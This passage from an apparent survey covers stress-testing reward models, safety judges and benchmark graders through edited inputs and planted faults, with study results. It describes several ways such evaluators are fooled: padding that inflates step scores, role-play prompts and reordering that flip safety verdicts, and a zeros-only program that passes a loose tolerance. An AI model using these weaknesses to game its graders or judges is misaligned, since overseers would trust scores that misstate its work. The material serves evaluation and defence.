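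All ten reward models in the study lost accuracy under many of the edits, but their weaknesses differed. One of the safety edits puts a harmful request inside a role-play prompt meant to overcome a model's safety training. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 70B preferred the refusal in 91% of cases without this prompt and in 8% with it. A smaller Skywork model improved from 91% to 96% with the same edit.

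A change in accuracy can understate the number of violations, because some reversals correct an earlier mistake. The accuracy of the reward model QRM-Llama3.1-8B on code rose from 70% to 91% when both responses received the comment "bad". At least a fifth of the pairs must therefore have changed order, each violating the relation. A tester should report the number of reversals in each direction as well as the accuracy.

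### Training for stability

Wu and colleagues also tried to repair the problem. They trained a reward model on responses with human ratings, *s*, and added a penalty for scoring a paraphrase differently from the original:

(*RM*(*x*, *y*) − *s*)² + *α*(*RM*(*x*, *y*) − *RM*(*x*, *ỹ*))²

The first term rewards agreement with the rating, and *α*, set to 10, controls the weight of the penalty. The next table compares reward models trained with and without the penalty.

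| Type of prompt | Original inputs: without → with penalty | Edited inputs: without → with penalty | Loss from editing, in points: without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 |

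The penalty roughly halved the loss of accuracy on chat prompts. It also helped with edits quite unlike paraphrasing, which suggests that the reward model learned more than to recognise paraphrases. But the last column overstates the benefit, because the loss can also be smaller when a model starts from a lower accuracy. On safety prompts, the model trained with the penalty was less accurate on both the original and the edited inputs. Wu and colleagues suggest that this was because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

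### Scoring the steps of an argument

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so its scores can depend on the number and order of the steps. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tests such models with three edits that keep the final answer the same. Suppose a solution calculates *a* = 2 × 3 = 6, then *b* = 5 − 1 = 4, then *a* + *b* = 10. Padding adds a sentence that restates the progress so far. Reordering swaps the first two steps, which do not depend on each other. The third edit adds confident words such as "clearly".

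The tests measure two kinds of damage. Score inflation is the share of solutions whose score rises by more than 10%. Loss of correlation is the fall in the correlation between scores and correctness. One can occur without the other. If padding raised every score by the same amount, the scores would be inflated but still separate right from wrong answers as well as before. If reordering moved scores up and down at random, the average could stay the same while the correlation fell.

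When the overall score is the average of the step scores, the effect of padding is simple to calculate. Adding *m* steps with average score *q* to a solution of *k* steps with average score *r* changes the overall score by

*m*(*q* − *r*) ÷ (*k* + *m*)

For example, adding two restatements that score 0.9 to four steps that average 0.6 raises the solution's overall score from 0.6 to 0.7, a 17% increase, even though the restatements contain no new reasoning.

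Shihab and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to write five solutions to each of 1,000 math problems and to introduce an error into half of the solutions. After removing unusable cases, they had 4,687 solutions.

| Reward model | Correlation before editing | Loss from padding | Loss from reordering | Inflated by padding | Inflated by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
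| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Confident words lowered the correlation between scores and correctness by at most 0.02. RLHFlow-PRM looks the most stable, but its scores were barely related to correctness to begin with, so its correlation had little room to fall.

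Shihab and colleagues attribute the effect of reordering to random noise in the scores. But they also found that Math-Shepherd's scores for incorrect solutions drifted upwards while those for correct solutions stayed about the same. Random noise would not cause this drift, which is more worrying than noise because it favours wrong answers. Some of the effect may also come from invalid edits. People checked a sample of 500 edited solutions and found that 11.3% of the reorderings were invalid, but nobody checked most of the edited solutions outside the sample.

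The result for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM appears to contradict Tiwari and colleagues, who found that added wording hardly affected the same model. One likely reason is that Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the overall score, while Shihab and colleagues used the average. Extra steps cannot raise the lowest score unless they change the scores of the other steps. A tester should therefore combine the step scores the same way the developer will during training.

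### Edits that should change the score

Testing sensitivity requires pairs of responses with a known difference in quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate such pairs for training. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The method, Crome, trains the reward model to prefer the better version. It also pairs existing answers with an unrelated question and trains the reward model to treat them as equally good, since neither answers the question.

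The same pairs can serve as a mutation test, with the worsened answers as mutants, if the developer has not trained on them, though Srivastava and colleagues do not describe them that way. The relation that two irrelevant answers should tie is less reliable, because if one contains instructions for making a poison and the other is harmless, the harmless one is still better.

Crome raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B from 79.1% to 85.5%, and its accuracy on the benchmark's safety prompts from 69.3% to 84.1%. A version that compares two answers directly also did better on 21 of 23 edits in a reproduction of reWordBench, none of which it had seen in training. Training on ties as well as quality-changing edits gave better results than training on the quality-changing edits alone, which supports testing both requirements together.

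Length and formatting often affect quality, although Crome assumes they do not. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a user may have asked for a table. A reward model that scores such a response higher is working correctly, so a test that requires equal scores would produce a false alarm. Translation raises the same problem. Zang and colleagues found that it significantly reduced the confidence of 22 of 26 reward models on chat prompts, but a good answer may be no more useful than a bad one if the user cannot read the new language.

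A safer test lets formatting affect the score but requires correctness to affect it more. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test to questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every correct answer should score higher than every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. If "red" scores 2.0, "green" 1.8 and a wrong answer 0.5, the reward model passes. If "green" scores only 0.7, the order is still right, but the model fails because an arbitrary preference for red affects the score more than correctness does. A model that gives every answer the same score fails both conditions. To test formatting, a tester could replace the colours with plain and formatted versions of one correct answer.

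### Whether the tests predict the results of training

A test is most useful if reward models that do well on it also produce better language models. Ordinary accuracy does not reliably predict this. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the language model trained on its scores.

Malik and colleagues found that how well a benchmark predicts a reward model's usefulness depends on how developers use the reward model. In best-of-*n* selection, a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and performance in best-of-16 selection was 0.87, though the questions with several right answers predicted this performance less well than most other parts of the benchmark. The researchers also tested 17 reward models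 in reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a language model towards responses that the reward model rates higher. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all did about equally well. Some reward models with high benchmark scores did badly because their developers had built them from a different model than the one being trained.

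Checking the reasons behind a reward model's verdict may help. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write an explanation before choosing a response. On one benchmark, accuracy correlated with later performance at 0.366, while a score that also required a sound explanation correlated at 0.947. The accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%, so they could not have distinguished the reward models well.

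There is less evidence about stability. Wu and colleagues used their more stable reward model for best-of-64 selection and to choose training examples. A language-model judge preferred the results to those from the ordinary reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) also made a reward model more resistant to misleading edits, but the language models trained with it were about as good as before or slightly better.

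Zang and colleagues report the strongest link between test results and language model training. They took five reward models that had done well in their stability tests and five that had done badly, and trained two language models with each. The first was trained normally, while the second was given edited prompts and encouraged to respond in altered styles. The worse a reward model's test result, the less often GPT-5 preferred the second language model to the first, with a rank correlation of −0.881. This shows that the test can predict how much such edits disrupt training, but not which reward model produces the best language model, because GPT-5 only compared language models trained with the same reward model. The correlation may also be weaker in other settings, since choosing reward models from the two extremes tends to strengthen it and the training prompts came from the same collection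 as the test.

Reinforcement learning can also find weaknesses that fixed edits miss. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on competition mathematics, using only the scores of process reward models. The scores rose above 0.9 while fewer than 4% of the answers were correct. A model this small would solve few of these problems anyway, but the scores did not reflect that. Changes in style accounted for about 43% of the gain in score, even though rewording and padding had hardly changed the scores in the fixed tests. Before relying on a reward model, a developer should therefore do a short training run and compare the scores with an independent measure, such as the share of correct answers.

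## Testing language models used as safety judges

A safety judge reads up to three inputs: a rubric that defines what counts as unsafe, the response it must judge (usually with the prompt that led to it), and any context it may need, such as the meaning of a new slang word. If a tester changes one input and keeps the others fixed, any change in the verdict beyond the judge's ordinary inconsistency must come from that edit.

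| What the tester changes | An edit that should not change the verdict | An edit that should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Add spelling mistakes | Add instructions for making a weapon to a harmless answer |
| Rubric | Reword a rule without changing its meaning | Forbid something that the old rule allowed and the response contains |
| Context | Explain a word that does not appear in the response | Explain that a harmless-looking word in the response is slang for an illegal drug |

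Ludwick and Hsiao's SANE and the Judge Reliability Harness both change the text being judged, so they do not show how a judge would react to a different rubric.

### Joining and reordering responses

Fandina, Choshen and colleagues at IBM published an early set of tests for responses in *How Safe is Your Safety Metric?* (2024). They sent a small language model 1,000 prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, then scored its replies with two reward models and two judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The judges gave marks from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). The researchers then joined several prompts and their replies into longer texts and scored those too.

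Let *s*(*P*, *R*) be the score for prompt *P* and reply *R*, and let + mean that one text follows another. The tests check three relations:

- **Repetition:** *s*(*P* + *P*, *R* + *R*) ≈ *s*(*P*, *R*), and the same for any number of copies.
- **Grouping:** if every pair is unsafe according to the tool, the joined text should be unsafe too. If every pair is safe, the joined text should be safe.
- **Order:** *s*(*P*₁ + *P*₂, *R*₁ + *R*₂) ≈ *s*(*P*₂ + *P*₁, *R*₂ + *R*₁).

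These are metamorphic relations, although Fandina and colleagues do not use the term. Neither do the researchers who later tested judges with noisy text, reworded policies and new definitions of safety. The grouping relation does not always hold for safe texts, because harmless fragments can be dangerous together, but that should be rare when the prompts are unrelated.

The reward models failed the repetition test. Their scores fell when the same text was repeated, indicating greater harm. Repetition did not affect either judge's scores, but GPT-3.5 failed the grouping test. The researchers took 50 pairs that GPT-3.5 had marked 4 or 5 and joined them at random into 1,000 groups of four. It marked 203 of these groups as safe. GPT-4o marked only 2 groups as safe when tested in the same way on pairs that it had itself marked 4 or 5.

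GPT-4o did much worse on the order test. When given groups of sixteen pairs, it marked 80% of them as safe if the lowest-scoring pairs came first, about 40% if the order was random, and 1% if the highest-scoring pairs came first. At least 79% of the groups therefore lost their safe verdict only because the order changed. Someone could exploit this by putting harmless material before harmful material.

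GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models, so these rates are weak evidence about current judges. The tests are still useful because they need no human labels, but they start from the judge's own marks and cannot show whether those marks are right. A tester with some responses that people have labelled harmful can also join them to other text and check that the judge marks every result as unsafe.

### Spelling mistakes that look like bias

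Much of the text that judges read comes from places like social media, where spelling and punctuation are often poor. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether such noise affects judges of social bias. Each of their 3,822 items describes two named people and asks a question that invites a stereotype. For example, one of two employees on a double shift is exhausted by noon, and the question is which of them lacked stamina. The judge had to decide whether a language model's free-text answer picked one of the two people or neither, and the researchers counted picking either person as biased.

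They then added typing errors or informal spellings to the answers, removed punctuation, or did all three. They also tried informal spellings with particles from other varieties of English, such as "lah". The table gives results at a realistic noise level, where each word had a 30% chance of a typing error.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by missing punctuation | Verdicts changed by typing errors | Neutral to biased, typing errors | Biased to neutral, typing errors |
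|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3% | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.5% | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.7% | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |

Llama classified about 55% of the original answers as neutral. After typing errors were added, it changed 11% of those verdicts to "biased", but only 0.1% of its "biased" verdicts to "neutral". The share of answers classified as biased therefore rose by about six percentage points, although the answers' meaning had not changed. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to interpret the whole answer to classify it as neutral, whereas one intact fragment can be enough to suggest bias.

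The items come from only 42 questions, each repeated with 91 pairs of names, but a few odd questions did not cause the imbalance. With all three kinds of noise combined, Llama made more changes from neutral to biased than the reverse on 41 of the 42.

The paper also claims that the imbalance fades as judges become more robust. The evidence for this is mixed, because Gemma changed the fewest verdicts but still had a significant imbalance of 31 to 9. GPT-5.4's changes were nearly balanced, which is what ordinary inconsistency would produce. Nobody checked whether people could still understand every noisy answer. Nobody checked whether the judges picked the person who fit the stereotype either, so the results show that noise makes some judges report a preference where they had reported none, but not that it makes them endorse stereotypes.

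### Rewording the policy

A judge's verdict should depend on what the rubric means, not on how someone happened to phrase it. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this with judges that read records of AI agents' actions and decide whether they comply with a safety policy. They set out three principles:

1. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning should not change the verdict.
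2. Making the policy more lenient should change verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe", and not the other way.
3. Any remaining instability should mostly affect ambiguous cases, on which people also disagree.

The first two principles check each other, since a judge that ignored the policy would satisfy the first but fail the second.

The test policy had six rules, one of which forbade sharing private information without verified authorisation. Three kinds of rewording were meant to keep the meaning. They changed the grammar ("must not be shared by the agent"), substituted synonyms ("is prohibited from disclosing"), or moved exceptions to the front, so that the rule began with the case in which sharing is acceptable. Two other kinds were meant to change the meaning slightly, for instance by replacing "must not" with "should avoid". Three people had to agree that every meaning-preserving version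 kept features of the original rule such as its scope, exceptions and strictness.

To allow for ordinary inconsistency, Weng and colleagues ran each judge three times on identical inputs and calculated

excess change rate = verdicts changed after rewording − verdicts changed between identical runs,

with both terms as percentages. They tested four small models, which companies often use as judges because they are cheap, and one larger model, GPT-5.6-sol.

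| Judge | Changed between identical runs | Excess, all meaning-preserving edits | Excess, moved exceptions | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

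The excess over all meaning-preserving edits was statistically significant for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini. Gemini's figure excludes the many answers it returned in an unreadable format. Counting each of these as a changed verdict gives an excess of 26.6%.

The correction for noise may subtract too much. Weng and colleagues treat the majority verdict of the three identical runs as the original verdict, and a new run disagrees with a majority less often than with another single run. If a judge calls a record unsafe 90% of the time, for example, a new run will disagree with the majority of three about 12% of the time and with a single run 18% of the time. A rewording that had no effect would then show an excess of −6 points. This could explain GPT-5.6-sol's negative figures, and it may hide a real effect in the noisier judges.

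Some of the rewordings may also change the meaning. The published example of synonyms replaces "authorization" with "consent", but a company can authorise an agent to share a customer's data without the customer's consent. A judge could therefore be right to change its verdict.

The paper concludes that judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones and cannot tell them apart, but its results do not support this for large changes of meaning. Moving from the strict to the lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, several times the effect of any harmless rewording, and all but one of those changes were from "unsafe" to "safe". The conclusion fits small changes of meaning better. For Claude, replacing "must not" with "should avoid" produced an excess of 4.9%, less than the 6.4% from moving an exception.

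The judges may have responded too strongly to the lenient policy. Each record in this test had two human labels, one based on a strict standard and the other on a lenient one. The labels agreed on 150 of the 200 records. A judge that followed the labels would have changed its verdict only on the other 50, but the four small judges changed theirs on 30% to 68% of the 150. Some of these changes may be justified, because the labellers' standards were not identical to the policies in the test. Still, Claude changed its verdict almost as often when the labels agreed (31%) as when they did not (34%), so it apparently applied the lenient policy with little regard for how clear the case was.

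For the third principle, Weng and colleagues count a change of verdict as unreasonable if the rewording preserved the policy's meaning and the case was clear. Between 18% and 43% of the small judges' changes were unreasonable. These rates are hard to interpret because they depend on the mix of cases. About two-thirds of the relevant cases for Claude and DeepSeek were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewording preserved the meaning. If changes fell evenly on all cases and rewordings, 2/3 × 3/5 = 40% would be unreasonable. The rates for Claude (31%) and DeepSeek (43%) show that their instability was not heavily concentrated in ambiguous cases, but not that rewording caused it. GPT-5.6-sol also had a rate of 31%, even though rewording the policy changed its verdicts no more often than rerunning the judge did.

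### Definitions that judges do not follow

A judge's verdicts can also change too little. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges, three of them built specifically for safety. In their account, a judge first works out what the text is about and how severe it is, then applies the policy to decide whether that is allowed. Extra context can change the first step, and a new policy should change the second.

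A test of the use of context included 194 English prompts containing slang or references to events from after July 2024, which many of the judges had not seen in training. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unsafe prompts that a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) Explanations of unrelated terms did little harm. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which relied on local knowledge, explanations gave no consistent benefit, probably because most of the judges already knew the terms.

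Alloula and colleagues were surprised that judges kept most of their verdicts when given an explanation of the slang. The verdicts that changed tended to involve rarer words. An unchanged verdict is not always a failure, because if a judge had correctly guessed that a prompt was safe, an explanation of the slang should not change its answer. The improvement in F1 is therefore better evidence than the number of changed verdicts.

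The results on policies are more worrying. The standard policy forbids serious content in five categories, such as self-harm and sexual content, but allows neutral information about them. One variant classed all mentions of self-harm as safe and all mentions of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed any mention of any category as unsafe, even a request for self-harm support resources. On the multilingual prompts, judges changed an average of 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. They were also about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one, which suggests that they were largely applying a definition of safety learned in training.

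One test used an absurd policy that defined any mention of a ball sport as unsafe and everything else as safe. Most judges applied it almost perfectly to texts about sports and school subjects, which helped to rule out a general inability to follow instructions. But when the texts contained harmful requests unrelated to sport, the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya wrongly called 15% to 45% of them unsafe.

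Alloula and colleagues also removed the words "safe" and "unsafe" and asked the judges to sort texts into categories 1 and 2, using the same definitions. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts when given a new policy. This suggests that the idea of safety triggers the definition learned in training. However, the new instructions also spelled out what belonged in each category, which may have made the rules easier to follow.

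More changes did not always mean better judgements. Accuracy under the new policies rose in eight of ten comparisons, but in one it fell from 68% to 49%, where guessing would score 50%. A test of whether a judge follows a new policy should therefore count how many changes are in the right direction.

These results seem to conflict with those of Weng and colleagues, whose judges changed a third or more of their verdicts when the policy became lenient. The two studies used different judges and texts, so their results cannot be compared directly. The results may differ because Weng and colleagues used strict and lenient policies to tell the judge which way to lean in doubtful cases, whereas Alloula and colleagues told it to allow or forbid particular things contrary to its training. A developer who writes an unusual policy should test the judge on cases where that policy departs from common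 practice, because ordinary cases will not show whether the judge applies the policy.

### Planting defects in the text being judged

*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) applies mutation testing to judges of class diagrams. Software engineers use these diagrams to show the main concepts in a system and how they are related. A diagram for a clinic might link patients to appointments and appointments to doctors. The judge compares the diagram with a written description of the system and lists any problems. Several diagrams can fit the same description, so there is no single correct diagram to compare with.

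The researchers applied each of eleven mutation operators to 50 diagrams where possible, which produced 547 mutants. They ran three language models with two prompts each, giving six versions of the judge and 3,282 judgements. The six versions killed 82.4% of the mutants overall.

| Planted defect | Share killed |
|---|---|
| Remove an attribute (a property of a concept, such as a patient's name) | 62.3% |
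| Remove a class (a concept) | 72.6% |
| Remove a relationship | 72.8% |
| Reverse a relationship | 76.3% |
| Add a plausible but unjustified class | 76.5% |
| Add a plausible but unjustified attribute | 77.2% |
| Add an irrelevant relationship | 77.5% |
| Add a class that concerns technical implementation | 86.6% |
| Add an attribute that concerns technical implementation | 92.6% |
| Add a class from an unrelated subject | 95.8% |
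| Add an attribute from an unrelated subject | 97.8% |

The judges noticed things that did not belong more reliably than things that were missing. The overall score hides this difference.

The researchers automatically checked whether a judge had found a defect by comparing a short description of the defect, such as "the class Library is missing", with each problem the judge listed. A small language model measured how similar the sentences were, and a similarity of at least 0.55 counted as a kill. On 209 judgements that people had checked, 86% of the kills the method reported were genuine, and it found 95% of all genuine kills.

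Under this rule, a mutant can count as killed even if the judge had already reported the same problem in the original diagram, so a judge that lists many problems will kill some mutants by chance. Delcourt and colleagues had people check 428 problems that the judges reported in unaltered diagrams. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.3-codex killed almost the same share of mutants, 86.6% and 87.1%. However, only 35.5% of the problems that GPT-5-mini reported were valid, compared with 63.7% for GPT-5.3-codex.

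Delcourt and colleagues call mutation testing a complement to human annotation. People who check a judge's reports can find false ones, but not the defects the judge missed. Planted defects reveal those misses, but only for the kinds of defect the tester thought of. Human checking is also slow and subjective. Two annotators initially gave the same label to only 65% of the reported problems. The two methods agreed on which judge was better in 11 of 15 pairs, a correlation of 0.624. With only six judges, a correlation that strong would arise by chance almost one time in five.

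To adapt the method from checking class diagrams to judging safety, a tester would need to replace the starting material, the operators and the rule for counting kills. The starting responses should comply with the safety rubric, because adding a second violation to an unsafe response cannot change the verdict. Each operator should break a particular rule in both obvious and subtle ways, for example by adding a dangerous instruction or removing a required check. If the judge returns only "safe" or "unsafe", a mutant is killed when the verdict changes from "safe" to "unsafe". People should check a sample of the mutants to confirm that they break the rubric.

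Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, comes closer to such a test. The study planted 300 faults in correct records of a simulated customer-service agent, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. It compared how often each judge flagged the faulty records with how often it flagged the original records they came from:

paired difference = share of mutants flagged − share of their originals flagged

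| Judge | Mutants flagged | Clean records flagged | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, reading only the request and final reply | 61.3% | 33% | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, told to check every step | 85.7% | 0% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to check every step | 99.0% | 100% | −0.01 |

Llama flagged every clean record, so the fact that it also flagged the largest share of mutants does not show that it was the best judge. The judge that read only the final reply had a milder form of the same problem. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so this judge received the same text for the mutant and the original. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the mutants of each of these kinds, all out of suspicion, since it had no way to detect the faults. The 14B judge that checked every step found every fault in the agent's actions that left the reply unchanged, but it usually missed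 false promises that the study had added to the reply.

### Reporting stability and sensitivity together

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting two numbers for every judge, invariance and sensitivity. A useless judge can get a perfect score on either one alone. Invariance is the share of verdicts that stay the same after edits that should not matter, and sensitivity is the share that change after edits that should.

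| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "safe" every time | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Changes its verdict after any edit | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Seven judges of scientific claims, on average | 94.5% | 31.9% | 63.2% |
| Ideal judge | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third row comes from an experiment in which the seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. This is not a safety task either, but it shows that judges can look reliable when tested only for invariance. Their verdicts almost always stayed the same after harmless rewording, but they missed about two-thirds of the edits that changed the correct verdict, such as those that exaggerated a claim. They detected edits that extended a claim to more situations more often than edits that only made it more confident.

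Averaging the two numbers hides which failure a judge has. The Policy Invariance Score, Weng and colleagues' proposed summary of their three principles, has a related flaw. It depends on whether verdicts that change under a more lenient policy change in the right direction, but not on how many change. A judge that changed one verdict in 200, in the right direction, and never changed any others would get a perfect score.

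Some judges give a numerical score, and the developer chooses the cut-off between "safe" and "unsafe". Moving the cut-off can make a judge more sensitive but less invariant, so comparisons of two judges' sensitivity should use cut-offs that give them about the same invariance.

A report on a safety judge should give both numbers separately for the response, the rubric and the context, along with how often the judge's results change between identical runs. Alloula and colleagues found that judges which used context well were not reliably better at following new policies. The report should also name the exact policy and model version. When Weng and colleagues repeated their test with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini's excess change rate rose from 1.1%, the smallest of the four small judges, to 6.1%, the largest.

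## Testing the graders and software behind capability evaluations

The grader in a capability evaluation, whether a language model or ordinary code, can accept a wrong solution (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection).

Whether a grader's false rejections or false acceptances are worse depends on how people use the score. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, false rejections make a model look safer than it is. If developers use the same grader to reward a model during training, false acceptances are usually worse. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) points out that false acceptances can reinforce failed attempts, while false rejections only withhold credit from good ones.

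Let *t* be the share of tasks that a model really solves, *a* the share of wrong solutions that the grader accepts, and *b* the share of correct solutions that it rejects. Then

measured success rate = *t*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *t*)*a*.

If a grader accepts 10% of incorrect solutions and rejects 10% of correct ones, a model that solves 10% of the tasks scores 18%, and one that solves 90% scores 82%. A model that solves half the tasks scores exactly 50% because the two kinds of error cancel out, so an accurate overall score does not show that the grader is reliable.

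Mutants provide evidence only about *a*, because every mutant is wrong. Even a grader that rejected every submission, including correct ones, would kill them all. The share of mutants that survive is also not a direct estimate of *a*, unless models make the same mistakes that the mutation operators introduce.

### Counting only mutants that a valid input can kill

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, applied mutation testing to KernelBench, a benchmark that asks models to write fast programs for graphics processors (GPUs). Its grader runs each submission and a trusted reference program on five sets of random inputs. It accepts the submission if every output satisfies

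|submission − reference| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |reference|.

The grader needs some tolerance because computers round after each calculation, so two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. But the tolerance may also hide real faults. Du and colleagues measured how often the grader misses a fault, in five steps:

1. They had a language model write a GPU program for each of 188 problems, and kept only programs that matched the official reference.
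2. They applied 124 mutation rules to these programs, which produced 10,303 mutants.
3. They removed 1,594 mutants that did not compile, 279 duplicates and 177 that were equivalent to the original, leaving 8,253.
4. They searched for a kill witness for each remaining mutant, found one for 7,384 and set the other 869 aside.
5. They ran the official test on the 7,384. It killed 6,136 and missed 1,248, or 16.9%.

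A kill witness must be a valid input, meaning one that the correct program passes. Otherwise, an input that made every program fail would count as a witness for every mutant.

The kill-witness rule keeps undetectable faults from counting against the grader, but it also biases the miss rate slightly in the grader's favour. Any official input that kills a mutant is itself a witness, so the official test missed all 869 excluded mutants. If all of them were real, detectable faults, the miss rate would be (1,248 + 869)/8,253 ≈ 25.7%. The true rate for this set of mutants therefore lies between 16.9% and 25.7%.

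The rate also varies widely with the kind of fault.

| Family | Example of a planted fault | Mutants with a witness | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Replace a plus sign with a minus sign | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Swap two axes of a table of numbers | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Break ties differently when finding the largest value | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Skip the last few items of a list | 1,735 | 22.9% |
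| Synchronisation | Remove an instruction that makes parallel processes wait for each other | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | Store a result with fewer digits | 271 | 78.6% |

Arithmetic faults make up almost half the mutants and are the easiest to detect, so they lower the overall miss rate. Giving each fault family equal weight would raise it to about 28%. The overall rate therefore depends partly on how many mutants each rule happened to produce.

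The figure for precision faults depends heavily on one rule, which stores results in a format with about three significant digits. The official test missed 169 of the 183 mutants this rule produced, but only about half of the other precision mutants. Rounding to three digits normally changes a number by far less than the 1% that the benchmark allows. Some developers would not call this rounding a fault, although the format also cannot store numbers above 65,504.

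### How a program that returns only zeros can pass

One KernelBench problem shows how a tolerance can make a test meaningless. The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. This problem applies it to 393,216 numbers at once, so the average output is 1/393,216 ≈ 0.0000025.

Softmax makes each output proportional to *e*ˣ, where *x* is the corresponding input. The official inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so the largest output is at most *e* ≈ 2.72 times the smallest. It is therefore at most 2.72 times the average, or about 0.000007. A program that returns zero everywhere is off by at most this much on each output. The grader allows an error of 0.01, over 1,400 times as much, so the program passes.

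Repeating the test with new random inputs cannot help, because the bound holds for all numbers between 0 and 1. The same range hides other faults completely. For example, a common operation called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so deleting a ReLU that acts directly on a program's inputs changes nothing if those inputs are never negative.

### Using the results to improve the test

Researchers can also use the record of which inputs kill which mutants to evaluate proposed repairs. KernelBench-Verified, a 2026 revision of the benchmark, adds inputs multiplied by constants such as 3 and −1 and makes the tolerance ten times tighter. Its developers could not tell how much each change contributed. On a larger set of 8,215 mutants, which included faults in complete neural networks, Du and colleagues found that the revision raised the detection rate by 8.5 percentage points, 4.0 from the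 new inputs and 4.5 from the tighter tolerance. Such a split can depend on which change is applied first, since both may catch some of the same faults.

Multiplying the inputs by a constant doesn't change their shape, so it cannot reveal a program that fails only on lists of an unusual length. This limitation matters for real submissions too. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) re-examined a published set of model-written KernelBench programs and found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points because it varied only the values of its inputs, not their shapes or layout in memory.

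Harsher inputs can cause tests to reject correct programs. When large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, rounding errors can be large relative to the correct total, so two correct programs may differ by more than the tolerance. Du and colleagues tested a published method that draws inputs from a range covering six powers of ten. It killed 86.2% of the mutants but also rejected correct programs 107 times. They had to reconstruct the method from its description, so the original may behave differently. In an earlier audit, they guessed the input sizes used by KernelBench-Verified and wrongly blamed it for false rejections that their guess had caused.

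Two other problems cannot be tested fairly at the official tolerance, so any score on them is noise. Du and colleagues compared the reference program's ordinary output with its output at higher numerical precision, and the two differed by more than the tolerance allows.

Du and colleagues also used the record to choose a small set of inputs for each problem, repeatedly adding the input that killed the most remaining mutants. To check for overfitting to known faults, they chose inputs using half of the mutants and tested them on the other half.

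| Inputs per problem | All mutants killed | Held-out mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 official | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| 1 chosen | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| 2 chosen | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| 5 chosen | 100.0% | 96.6% |

Two well-chosen inputs detect faults much better than five random ones. However, Du and colleagues did not hold out whole families of rules, so the 94.8% figure measures how well the inputs detect new examples of familiar faults.

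The mutation rules may not match the mistakes models make. To check this, Du and colleagues asked a language model to write highly optimised programs for 60 problems, and three were wrong. One did not compile, and the other two had faults that fit the families in the table. This is encouraging, but there are far too few cases to establish that the rules are realistic.

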